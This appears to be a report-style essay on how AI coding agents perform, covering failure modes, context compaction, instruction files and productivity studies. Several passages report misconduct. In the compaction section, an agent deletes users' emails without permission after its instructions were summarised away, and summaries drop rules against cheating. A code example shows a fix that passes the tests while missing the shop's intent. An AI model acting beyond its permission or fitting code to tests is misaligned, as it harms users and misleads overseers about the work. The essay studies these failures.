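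The exception was the task of writing routes between positions. The engineers had to write a forward and a backward routine for every pair, so n positions need n × (n − 1) routines, or 20 for five positions and 90 for ten. Each routine is simple, and the whole job is easy to specify. On both days, the solutions written with the agent worked at least as well as those written without it, though on the first day the team lead found them less readable. On the second day, one engineer with the agent ran out of time, while another finished in 15 minutes, as fast as the most experienced engineer working without AI.

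The engineers' inexperience with agents explains part of the poor result. They asked the agent to make every change, even adding a comma, and it often regenerated whole sections of code. Its first answer was often a good start, but the conversations grew long and the agent moved away from what had been right. On the first day, with one exception, the engineers also ignored the instructions that the researchers had prepared for reversing movements and similar jobs. For the second day, the researchers set the RAPID manual and project rules to load automatically. An automatic check then found no violations of the company's programming standards in 5 of 8 solutions made with the agent, up from 2 of 10, but the number of finished tasks did not improve.

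Fares and Herbold conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots, but their evidence is thin. With the agent, the engineer who used AI almost daily finished two of six tasks, the one with the most robotics experience finished one, and the one who rarely or never used AI finished none. These results differ by only one or two tasks. All four engineers were experts in robotics, so the study can't show how someone without that knowledge would have done.

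RAPID's rarity is a poor explanation for the failures. Before the first day, the researchers had checked that the agent could write valid RAPID, and in earlier work a language model had successfully made small changes of the kind needed for three of the tasks. The agent finished none of those three. The model was much weaker than the best models of 2026, it couldn't see the robot, and its users were new to it, but the study can't show how much each of these contributed.

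### Karpathy's nanochat

Andrej Karpathy, by contrast, was working in a common language, Python, and had long experience with AI. In October 2025 he released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that build a small ChatGPT-like system from start to finish. It took him a little over a month, and he wrote most of it with autocomplete. Willison (2025) quotes a tweet in which Karpathy called Claude Code and Codex "net unhelpful" for the project.

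Karpathy explained why in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, saying the agents "kept thinking I'm writing normal code, and I'm not." Nanochat trains a model on eight graphics processors at once, which have to combine their results after each step. Most projects do this with DistributedDataParallel, a standard component of the PyTorch library. Karpathy had instead written his own routine inside the optimiser, the part of the program that updates the model's weights, but the agents kept trying to add the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and used outdated functions.

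Models helped with two parts of the project. One was a routine report. The other was the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which he wanted to rewrite in Rust to make it faster. Karpathy was fairly new to Rust, but he had a Python version that he fully understood, and he had tests. A test of this kind can be very short:

```
for text in samples:
    assert rust_tokenizer(text) == python_tokenizer(text)
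```

It fails if the two versions disagree on any sample, so he could catch mistakes in Rust code that he might have missed when reading it.

His opinion of agents changed within months. In early 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that they "basically didn't work before December", and Fortune (2026) reported in March that December had been the tipping point for him. In the No Priors interview that month, he took agents for granted and said that "everything is a skill issue", which puts more of the blame for failures on the person giving instructions. In these later remarks he was talking about his work in general. He may well find that a current agent respects an unusual design, but he didn't say so.

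Nanochat can no longer settle the question, because its code has been public for over a year and newer models may have trained on it. Others have also built on it. For example, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes using nanochat to test an agent that changes a neural network during training.

### Four recurring failures

The same kinds of mistake come up in many of these accounts. The online shop can illustrate them.

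**Falling back on the common pattern.** Suppose that the shop stores prices in cents, as its notes explain:

```
if basket >= 50: delivery = 0      # written by the agent
if basket >= 5000: delivery = 0    # correct: €50 is 5,000 cents
```

The first line would look right in most shops' code, but here it gives free delivery on anything that costs at least 50 cents. Karpathy's agents made this kind of mistake when they restored the standard component. A model can have the right information in its context window and still write the usual code. None of these studies measures how often this happens with current models, though violated instructions made up a growing share of the problems Tang and colleagues found.

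**Inventing an interface.** The agent calls a function that would be convenient but doesn't exist:

```
total = basket.total_after_voucher()       # no such function
total = basket.total() - voucher.amount    # what the shop's code offers
```

In many languages, the compiler rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist. Python reports the error only when the call runs, so an invented function can go unnoticed in code that no test reaches. The robotics engineers complained of "hallucinations", but Fares and Herbold did not count how many occurred.

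**Using an outdated version.** Libraries change, while much of the code in the training data stays as it was. For years, Python programmers added rows to a table with the first of these lines:

```
orders = orders.append(new_orders)          # removed in pandas 2.0
orders = pd.concat([orders, new_orders])    # current form
```

The pandas library removed the first form in 2023. New languages change even faster, and MoonBit gained a new kind of package in May 2025, after the training data for several of the tested models had been collected. An agent that calls a removed function can recover by reading the error message, but calling an older function that still works may cause no error, even if the function has a newer replacement.

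**Passing the tests while missing the intent.** Suppose that the shop's only tests are a €50 basket, which should ship free, and a €40 basket, which should not:

```
delivery = 0 if basket == 5000 else 495     # passes both tests
delivery = 0 if basket >= 5000 else 495     # what the shop wants
```

With the first line, a customer who spends €60 pays for delivery. Real cases are usually less obvious. For example, 22% of plausible Codex security patches treated only a symptom. That rate is for one difficult kind of repair, so it doesn't apply to agents' work in general.

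Engineering fundamentals help with all four failures, because a developer can pin library versions, compile the code and add a test for a €60 basket. Someone also has to know what the shop intended to deal with the first and last.

### An algorithm nobody had found

Results from late 2026 show that models can produce new things, so these failures can't be explained by saying that models only reproduce what they have seen. Karpathy came close to that explanation in October 2025, but his claim was weaker: he said that models were "not very good at code that has never been written before".

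One of these problems concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose five towns lie on a ring of five roads, and the council wants to keep them connected as cheaply as possible. It can close one road, so it should close the most expensive, which takes four comparisons to find. The remaining four roads are the minimum spanning tree. The question is how the work grows with the number of links, m, in a larger network with many overlapping rings.

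Researchers have long known a method that takes time proportional to m on average but relies on random choices. The best known method without randomness took longer by a factor that grows so slowly that it stays below five for any network one could build, but nobody had removed that factor. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta listed this as an open problem in autumn 2025, and so did an online entry on the *Minimum Spanning Tree* problem in August 2026.

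On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that solves a problem in computer science. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, calls it "a huge open problem for decades" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, and his wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on it. He quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

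One researcher then calculated that the new approach needs at most 944m comparisons, where m is the number of links in the network. Within the same month, Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reduced this to 5.824m and proved that some large networks need more than 1.641m. For a network with a million links, the maximum fell from 944 million comparisons to under 6 million.

GPT-6.2 Astra can't have copied the algorithm from its training data, because nobody had found one. It may have recombined known techniques, but most human research does that too. If recombination can solve a problem that had been open for decades, relying on it is no reason to expect failure on new work.

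There are other such cases. On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Both proofs came with code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Humans contributed more in other work. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) is based mainly on ideas that its researchers developed in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, and they checked the results themselves.

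We can't calculate a success rate from these successes, because people seldom publish the problems on which a model made no progress. The successes also don't show that the same model is good at everyday work. A model could well find a new algorithm and still overlook that a shop stores its prices in cents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he still mostly used Claude Opus 5.5, though this is one user's opinion.

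### Novelty or feedback?

The spanning-tree problem was new, but it can be stated in one sentence and experts can check a proposed solution. Nanochat used familiar methods, but many of the assumptions behind it were Karpathy's own. These cases suggest that whether an AI's work can be checked may matter more than how new the task is.

The cleanest evidence on feedback comes from experiments that change nothing else. *PROBE*, a benchmark by Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (unrelated to the bug-finding benchmark of the same name), gave six older models programming problems in five languages. When a program failed, the model received the error and could revise its answer twice. This consistently produced more correct programs, whereas adding a worked example to the prompt barely helped. The problems were ordinary, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar work, but the tests on esoteric languages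 also suggest that feedback helps.

The cases from working life support this idea less clearly. Karpathy could check the Rust tokenizer against a version he trusted, but Rust also has a great deal of public code, so the model had two advantages. The robotics agent lacked feedback from the simulator, but it also ran on a weak model. A good test would give the same agent and engineers simulator access on half of the tasks. Fares and Herbold plan to study whether such access helps.

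Feedback also helps only with the errors it reveals. Nogueira and colleagues found that models often forgot to import a library, let numbers grow too large for their storage, or used methods too slow for large inputs. Running the program once exposes the missing import. The storage error appears only if a test uses a large enough number, and the slow method only if a test has a large enough input and a time limit. A wrong test can also mislead an agent, as it did in some of Liu and colleagues' runs.

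Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can score. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* reports that Karpathy expects agents to improve fastest on such tasks for this reason. If so, agents succeed on checkable tasks partly because they practised them more in training, as well as because they get better information while doing them.

Feedback alone is not enough, because a model also has to be capable enough to use it. Claude Haiku 4.5 could run its Brainfuck programs without limit and still solved hardly any problems. For the strongest models, the lack of a reliable check now seems to predict failure better than novelty does. An engineer can often supply a check, for example by keeping an old version to compare against or by connecting the agent to a simulator. This is harder when the only check is a person's judgment, as with Karpathy's preference for code without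 extra error handling.

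## Large codebases and limited context

An agent can know the language and run the tests but still lack a fact it needs. Developers tend to call this a context problem, though it can arise in three different ways. For example, an agent might treat the online shop's prices as euros when they are in cents:

- The code does not fit in the context window, and the line that defines prices is in a file the agent never opened.
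- The file is in the window, along with 200,000 tokens of other material, but the model writes euros anyway.
- The code contains only numbers such as 5000, and nobody has written down that this means €50.

A larger context window helps when the code does not fit in the current one. If the code fits but the agent doesn't use it, a better model can help. A person has to supply any information the agent needs that nobody wrote down.

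### When the code does not fit

A million-line codebase is about ten million tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists context windows of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with no room left for instructions or test results, Claude Opus 4.5 could hold only 2% of that codebase and GPT-5.6 Sol about 10%.

Agents therefore search the code, read parts of it and, when the window fills, continue from a summary (developers call this compaction). Some also keep notes. Each step can lose a fact that matters later, for example when the shop wants a student discount:

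| Step | What the agent does | What it can miss or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for "discount" | A function named `price_reduction` |
| Partial reading | Opens the first 100 lines of the pricing file | An exception for gift cards on line 340 |
| Summary | Condenses two hours of work into a page | The developer's request to leave invoices alone |
| Notes | Records that the tax code causes a rounding error | That this was only a guess |

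*ContextBench* (2026) measured how well agents search and read code. Experienced developers marked the code needed to resolve 1,136 issues, chosen to be difficult. On a subset of 500, the simplest of five agents, running GPT-5, found 61% of the necessary lines on average. Only 30% of the lines it retrieved were necessary. The four more elaborate agents found 46% to 58% of the necessary lines. All five solved between 45% and 51% of the issues. Agents often opened the right code but failed to use it in the repair, so better searching alone would not have prevented every failure.

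Models sometimes do better when they read only parts of a text. Belcak and colleagues gave models questions about long documents, either with the whole text in the prompt or with files to search. Searching raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 1 to 31 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and settings, while the effect on Opus 4.5 ranged from a 0.4-point drop to a 40-point gain. But a question usually gives some idea of what to look for, while a coding request may leave out features that the change affects. For example, a developer who asks for a student discount may not mention gift cards.

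### What summaries lose

Belcak and colleagues also tested summaries on coding and command-line tasks. They compared agents that kept their full history with agents that summarised it at a fixed limit, or after every single action:

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best of four limits | After every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
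| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The third column overstates how well summaries work, because it shows whichever limit scored best. Even so, frequent summaries did little harm, possibly because most of these tasks are short. With full history, the median run peaked at 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, so summaries had little information to lose. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) likewise found that fewer than 1% of tasks filled a window of 262,144 tokens.

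Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used much longer jobs, such as rebuilding a program from scratch or reproducing a research paper. They triggered summaries at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The timing made no measurable difference to the scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at reproducing research papers with the earliest summaries and about 0.60 with summaries at 260,000 tokens or later. The experiment covered only a few tasks of each kind.

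The summaries also lost some of the prompt's rules, which the scores did not show. In the rebuilding tasks, the prompt had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out about two. Part of that increase may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models dropped more rules and also went through more summaries.

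Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, in which users had given 269 instructions before the session was summarized. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer a missing feature request from the half-finished code, but it can't infer from that code that the user asked it to leave invoices alone.

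A lost instruction can have serious consequences. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, a small model by 2026 standards. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before a summary, but deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 afterwards. Repeating the instruction straight after the summary reduced this to 13. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the user's constraints in a separate list and attaching it to every summary. In their tests, this preserved more than 90% of the constraints, compared with 17% in ordinary summaries.

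*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the reassuring scores. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway, and replaced its history with a summary a tenth as long. When the agent continued from the summary, it finished only 57% of the tasks on average. It finished 81% of the coding tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the summaries.

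However, the test allowed the agent only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so any detour could mean failure. The coding histories were also so short that a tenth of one was only a few hundred tokens. When Chen and colleagues stopped the coding runs a quarter of the way through, the agent did about as well with no summary (67%) as with one (64%), so poor summaries can't explain most of those failures. When they stopped the runs later, summaries raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points. If a summary omitted completed work, the agent repeated that work until it ran out of actions, and if a summary presented a guess as settled, the agent tended to stop too early.

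Newer tools are designed to avoid relying on a single summary. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Codex can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The announcement gives no separate measurement of how much this helps. Salle and colleagues tried something simpler, saving the full history to a file, which could help only if the agent consulted it at the right moment. The file didn't improve the scores of Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 on research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it.

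### When the code fits but the model uses it poorly

Early long-context models could accept much more text than they could use well. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes experiments in which models answered best when the necessary fact was at the beginning or end of the input, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle. In another test, where the question and the relevant passage had no words in common, 11 of 13 models fell below half of their short-input accuracy at 32,000 tokens. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models became less reliable on longer inputs, even on simple tasks.

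The best models have since become much better at finding a passage in a long text. In one common test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must give the answer to a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 at around a million tokens. By September, OpenAI reported 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra between 512,000 and a million tokens, and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Willison (2026) thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the long-standing difficulties with long inputs.

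Retrieving a passage is easier than reasoning with it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on the same problems with and without irrelevant text. A few hundred extra tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer additions shortened it by half. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems. The problems were mathematical, but unrelated files in a coding session might have a similar effect.

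Long tasks also require more steps, and each step can depend on earlier ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the effects of step count and history length on business decisions by comparing an ordinary history with one padded with extra text and one cut short. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 0.64 with the ordinary history and 0.50 with the shortened one.

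Suppose that an agent succeeds on 80% of two-step tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. A task with 32 steps is four doublings away:

- Ordinary history: 4 × 0.644⁴ ≈ 0.69, or a 41% chance of success.
- Shortened history: 4 × 0.50⁴ = 0.25, or a 20% chance.

Padding lowered success overall but did not significantly change how fast success fell as steps were added, so the number of dependent steps seems to cause most of the decline. The harm from shortening the history is also compatible with Belcak and colleagues' results, because their agents wrote a summary each time they reached the limit instead of simply losing the older text.

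Coding experiments partly support this. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that required different numbers of dependent repairs. The models succeeded less often when a task required more repairs, even among runs with similar amounts of text in the context window. Among runs of the same task, those with longer prompts did slightly better, if anything. In *WitnessGym*, which kept the type of bug the same, Codex with GPT-5.4 confirmed 80% of bugs when the relevant code was short and 52% when it was long. But longer code also involves more conditions and dependencies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

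Large changes remain difficult for the newest models. On OpenAI's internal set of database migrations, a kind of change that often affects many files, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 57.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7%. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the tasks or explain the failures, so the failures may have little to do with context.

### A million lines of jsdom

Domenic Denicola's account on domenic.me of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, contains examples of all three problems. Denicola maintains jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has just over a million lines of code. He had been in charge of it since 2012. In March and April 2025, he worked through 19 tasks, nine of them with AI allowed. He mostly used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

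Several of the AI-allowed tasks were repetitive. Denicola asked the agent for tests of dozens of known bugs and for event classes that follow published web specifications. Nearby folders contained many examples of jsdom's test style, but the agent didn't follow them. It left out the link to the bug report, repeated the test's name in two places and added too many comments. It also invented new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported.

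After Denicola had refined his prompt, the agent sometimes wrote three or four good tests in a row. Then it would go badly wrong, and he had to start a new session with the same prompt. He suspected that the context window had overflowed but couldn't confirm it. One batch of tests that he had estimated would take an hour took 4 hours and 20 minutes. This overrun is weak evidence by itself, since he also misjudged how long tasks would take without AI.

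The web specifications caused a different problem, because pasting a link didn't bring the relevant text into the window in a usable form, and the models had learned older versions in training. Older CSS rules have numbered constants, such as `CSSRule.CHARSET_RULE`, but newer rules do not. Gemini kept adding a constant for a newer rule, with an invented value of 16, even after Denicola objected. He knew that such constants were left over from when people designed web interfaces in the style of Java, but someone who knew only the pattern would also have expected the new constant.

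Most of what the agent got wrong was available in the code, which showed the test conventions, or in the public specifications. Denicola had the advantage of knowing which examples to copy, which patterns were obsolete and what each test was for. He had not written this down for the agent in Cursor's rules file because he doubted it was worth the effort for nine small tasks.

Some of these failures are probably much rarer now. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four agents, running models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-6 Sol, to add features to a small web application. Each feature allowed two working solutions, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. When all the existing code used the solution the agents would not have chosen by default, they matched that code in 359 of 360 trials. A current agent would therefore be more likely to copy the style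 of jsdom's tests, though jsdom is far larger and Gemini's mistaken belief about the specification was stronger than a preference between two valid options. Denicola's agents also got stuck on simple chores such as sorting filenames, but GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 88% on command-line tasks suggests that this is now less common too.

Salle and colleagues found that 2026 models still lose instructions during long sessions. Agents can also copy the wrong example. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, when code for the same part of the application used a different solution from code for a similar part, the agents nearly always followed the code for the same part. If that code is obsolete and nobody has said so, the agent will probably spread it further.

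### Do written instructions help?

An engineer who knows which code is obsolete can record that in a project instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 public projects on GitHub have one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest controlled test of whether these files help. It used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with an AI-generated file, and with no file.

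The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and the generated files lowered it by 2%, which could also be chance. Both made the agents take more steps, and the generated files raised costs by 23%. The agents followed the instructions in the files. For example, they used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the codebase did not help them reach the files relevant to the task any sooner.

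Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no effect on correctness either. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment would often have missed even a large effect. Khatri also found that most attempts that nearly succeeded had failed because of poor design or imprecise code, not because the agent lacked a fact about the project. One warning did seem useful. After reading that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran it 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. This comparison covers only five tasks.

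Zhu and colleagues obtained a very different result when they asked for a solution that contradicted the existing code in four open-source projects. Adding a rule to the instruction file raised the share of attempts that worked and followed the rule from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. In their small application, 59 of 60 attempts succeeded with a written rule, while 38 succeeded with a code example but no rule.

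The experiments measured different things. Gloaguen and Khatri scored whether the program passed its tests, and a program can pass while ignoring the project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote every task to include a precise specification, so the prompt may have already contained facts that an instruction file would otherwise have supplied. Zhu and colleagues chose rules that no agent could infer from the code, so an instruction file should help most there.

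A useful file for the online shop could therefore be short:

```
- Prices are in cents: 5000 means €50.
- Don't reorder the columns in invoices/. The accountant's
  software reads them by position.
- The old checkout/ code is obsolete. Copy checkout_v2/ instead.
- Run tests/pricing. The full suite takes 25 minutes.
```

The second line includes a reason, so a later developer can drop the rule if the accountant changes software. The reason also implies that renaming a column may be safe, but inserting one at the front isn't. These studies didn't test whether agents do better when rules come with reasons.

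Where developers store a rule also matters. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), several harnesses load an instruction file from a subfolder only when the agent opens something there, so the rule about invoices could go in the invoices folder. If the harness automatically adds a rule to each new window, the agent gets it even if the summary omits it, unlike a rule the developer typed hours earlier.

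Engineers can also point the agent to the relevant files or to a similar past change. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tested whether material from earlier tasks helped agents complete 376 related tasks. A short summary of the right earlier task gave the best results. When agents chose the material themselves, it often helped little and sometimes made results worse. The benchmark selected the right task automatically, so the results show that a good choice helps, but not how well engineers would choose.

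Dividing a job into smaller tasks reduces the number of dependent steps and summaries in each session. The engineer then has to keep track of how the parts fit together, which is easier for someone who knows the code. Denicola wrote that if he were redoing the work for maximum productivity, he would first write detailed descriptions of all nine AI-allowed tasks, with suggestions for implementing them. He would then run the agents in parallel and review one agent's work while the others continued.

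## Stronger models with the same people, and agents working alone

Detailed instructions like those Denicola would now write are worth the effort only while models need them. Amodei thinks people will soon add nothing to software work, as has already happened in chess. Researchers can look for signs of this by giving people a stronger model and seeing how much more they get done, or by leaving agents to work alone and seeing what they finish.

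### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it, and customers got it back on 1 July. In the meantime, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of issues from real projects, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%.

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment, because the government had changed the model while the developers and their projects stayed the same. Claude Code normally adds a line naming the model to each commit. Hua used the lines that developers had copied into public pull requests to identify 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

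The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days. In simplified form, the estimate is:

effect = average of the Fable 5 users' merge rates before and after the suspension − their rate during it − the same difference for the control group

For example, if the Fable 5 users' rates were 94% before, 92% during and 93% after, and the control group's rate stayed at 92%, the effect would be 93.5 − 92 − 0 = 1.5 points. Hua's actual estimate was 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to +4.3. Another influence could distort this estimate only if it affected just the Fable 5 users and started and ended with the suspension.

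The figure measures the effect of having access to Fable 5, which people did not always use. The group used it for 82% of their pull requests at first, but only 27% after it came back. Hua estimated a gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for a pull request that used Fable 5.

Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, comparing 1,208 developers' pull requests from the week before and the week after each upgrade. The merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). The design is weaker because these developers chose to upgrade, but the estimate is more precise.

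### Why the merge rate could hardly rise

The paper's title claims more than the suspension data can support. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so no model could have raised that rate by more than about 7 percentage points. A 1.4-point increase would mean that about a fifth of the remaining pull requests were also merged within a week, and a 4.3-point increase would mean that nearly 60% were. The data are consistent with either increase, and with no effect.

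A merge is also weak evidence of how much work went into a change. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it 95% of the time, and 90% had no approval from any other account. A merge therefore mostly shows that the developer was satisfied. If one developer spends an afternoon correcting Opus 4.8 and another gets the same change from Fable 5 in an hour, both end up with one merged pull request. The time between opening and merging a pull request doesn't reveal the difference either, because most of the work may happen before the developer opens it.

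Hua recognised the problem and checked outcomes that had more room to improve. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 75% and did not change with access to Fable 5, though the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points. Automated checks did not fail noticeably less often after the upgrades.

The number of pull requests merged per week is the most informative of these outcomes, because developers can use the time they save to write more code. After upgrading, developers merged 2.4% more than those who kept their old model, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. This rules out a large immediate jump in public output, but not a gain of 10% or time savings that people spent on something else.

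Hua suspects that developers mostly gave agents tasks that the older models could already do. The developers' pull request descriptions did not get longer after the upgrades, and the share of new features did not rise. Hua also cites a 2025 Anthropic survey in which more than half of 132 engineers and researchers said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work.

People do eventually give agents harder tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that many more Codex users were delegating day-long jobs by mid-2026 than at the start of the year. But users may not learn what a new model can do within a week of getting it, so comparing adjacent weeks would miss most of this adjustment.

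### The same task with two models

METR published a pilot study on 30 November 2026 that measured time more directly. All participants tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 / 4.4).

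Everyone had an AI model, so the design avoids the problem Becker and colleagues faced when developers refused to work without one. But the pilot used only one task, and METR describes such notes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its regular posts. The 1.8 is best read as a sign that the method can detect a difference, and as only a rough estimate of its size.

The figure also doesn't mean that the finished script ran 1.8 times as fast. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes at the start, and people with Opus 4.6 get it down to 20 minutes after eight hours of work. People with Fable 5 would reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, and perhaps 18 minutes after eight. The easy improvements come first in this kind of work, so a small difference in the final result can correspond to hours of effort.

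### How both results can be right

| | Fable 5 suspension | METR's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 |
| Work | Whatever developers chose | One optimisation task |
| Outcome | Merged within a week or not | Running time of the script |
| Room to improve | About 7 percentage points | The script can keep getting faster |

In a hypothetical week, a developer has four small bug fixes and one difficult optimisation to do. Opus 4.8 handles the fixes well enough, but the optimisation takes eight hours, compared with 4.4 with a stronger model. The stronger model saves the developer 3.6 hours, but the merge rate and the weekly count stay the same because the developer still merges five pull requests. If tasks like this optimisation make up a quarter of the developer's working time, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.75 + 0.25 / 1.8) ≈ 1.13 times as fast, provided review doesn't become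 slower.

A merge rate also doesn't measure how large the changes to a codebase are. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, using three LLMs to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each merged pull request without AI. The share of working days on which a contributor's merged work was estimated at more than 24 hours rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's headline comparison starts from 2% in the second quarter of 2025, but that was only two days out of 101.

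Epoch treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three LLM estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

None of this shows that skill has become less important. If a stronger model makes everyone 1.8 times as fast, an expert who used to be twice as fast as a beginner still is. To find out whether the gap shrinks, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger models to both experts and beginners.

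### How long a task agents can finish alone

METR's time horizon measures what a model can do without a person's help. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing people on a set of tasks, giving the same tasks to models and fitting a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

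Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 27 hours and a b of 1 would finish 90% of tasks that take a person three hours, but only 20% of those that take 108 hours.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November with much longer, more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, some abilities were still improving exponentially, and the time horizon in the earlier results had doubled every four months. At that rate, the invented 27-hour horizon would grow to 27 × 2^(12/4) =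 216 hours in a year, or more than five 40-hour weeks.

The numbers are uncertain. For the version of the test it used in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. But if horizons double every four months, even an error of that size equals only about five months of progress, so it hardly affects the argument that agents are improving quickly.

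The bigger question is whether the same progress applies to work that a program can't score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But a design could apparently clear that bar without being useful to METR, and one of its researchers expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

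### What agents finish at OpenAI

METR supplied the tasks in its test, whereas OpenAI has data on work that its researchers give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed that work without human intervention.

Mollick's rule is that delegating a task saves time when p × H > O, where p is the agent's chance of success, H is the time a person would need to do the task, and O is the time spent instructing the agent and checking its work. The last two columns of this table use these success rates to show how much time a researcher could spend on instructing and checking before delegation stopped saving time. They assume three hours of human work for the shorter tasks and six for the longer ones.

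| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October | Break-even in March | Break-even in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 min | 83 min |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 min | 126 min |

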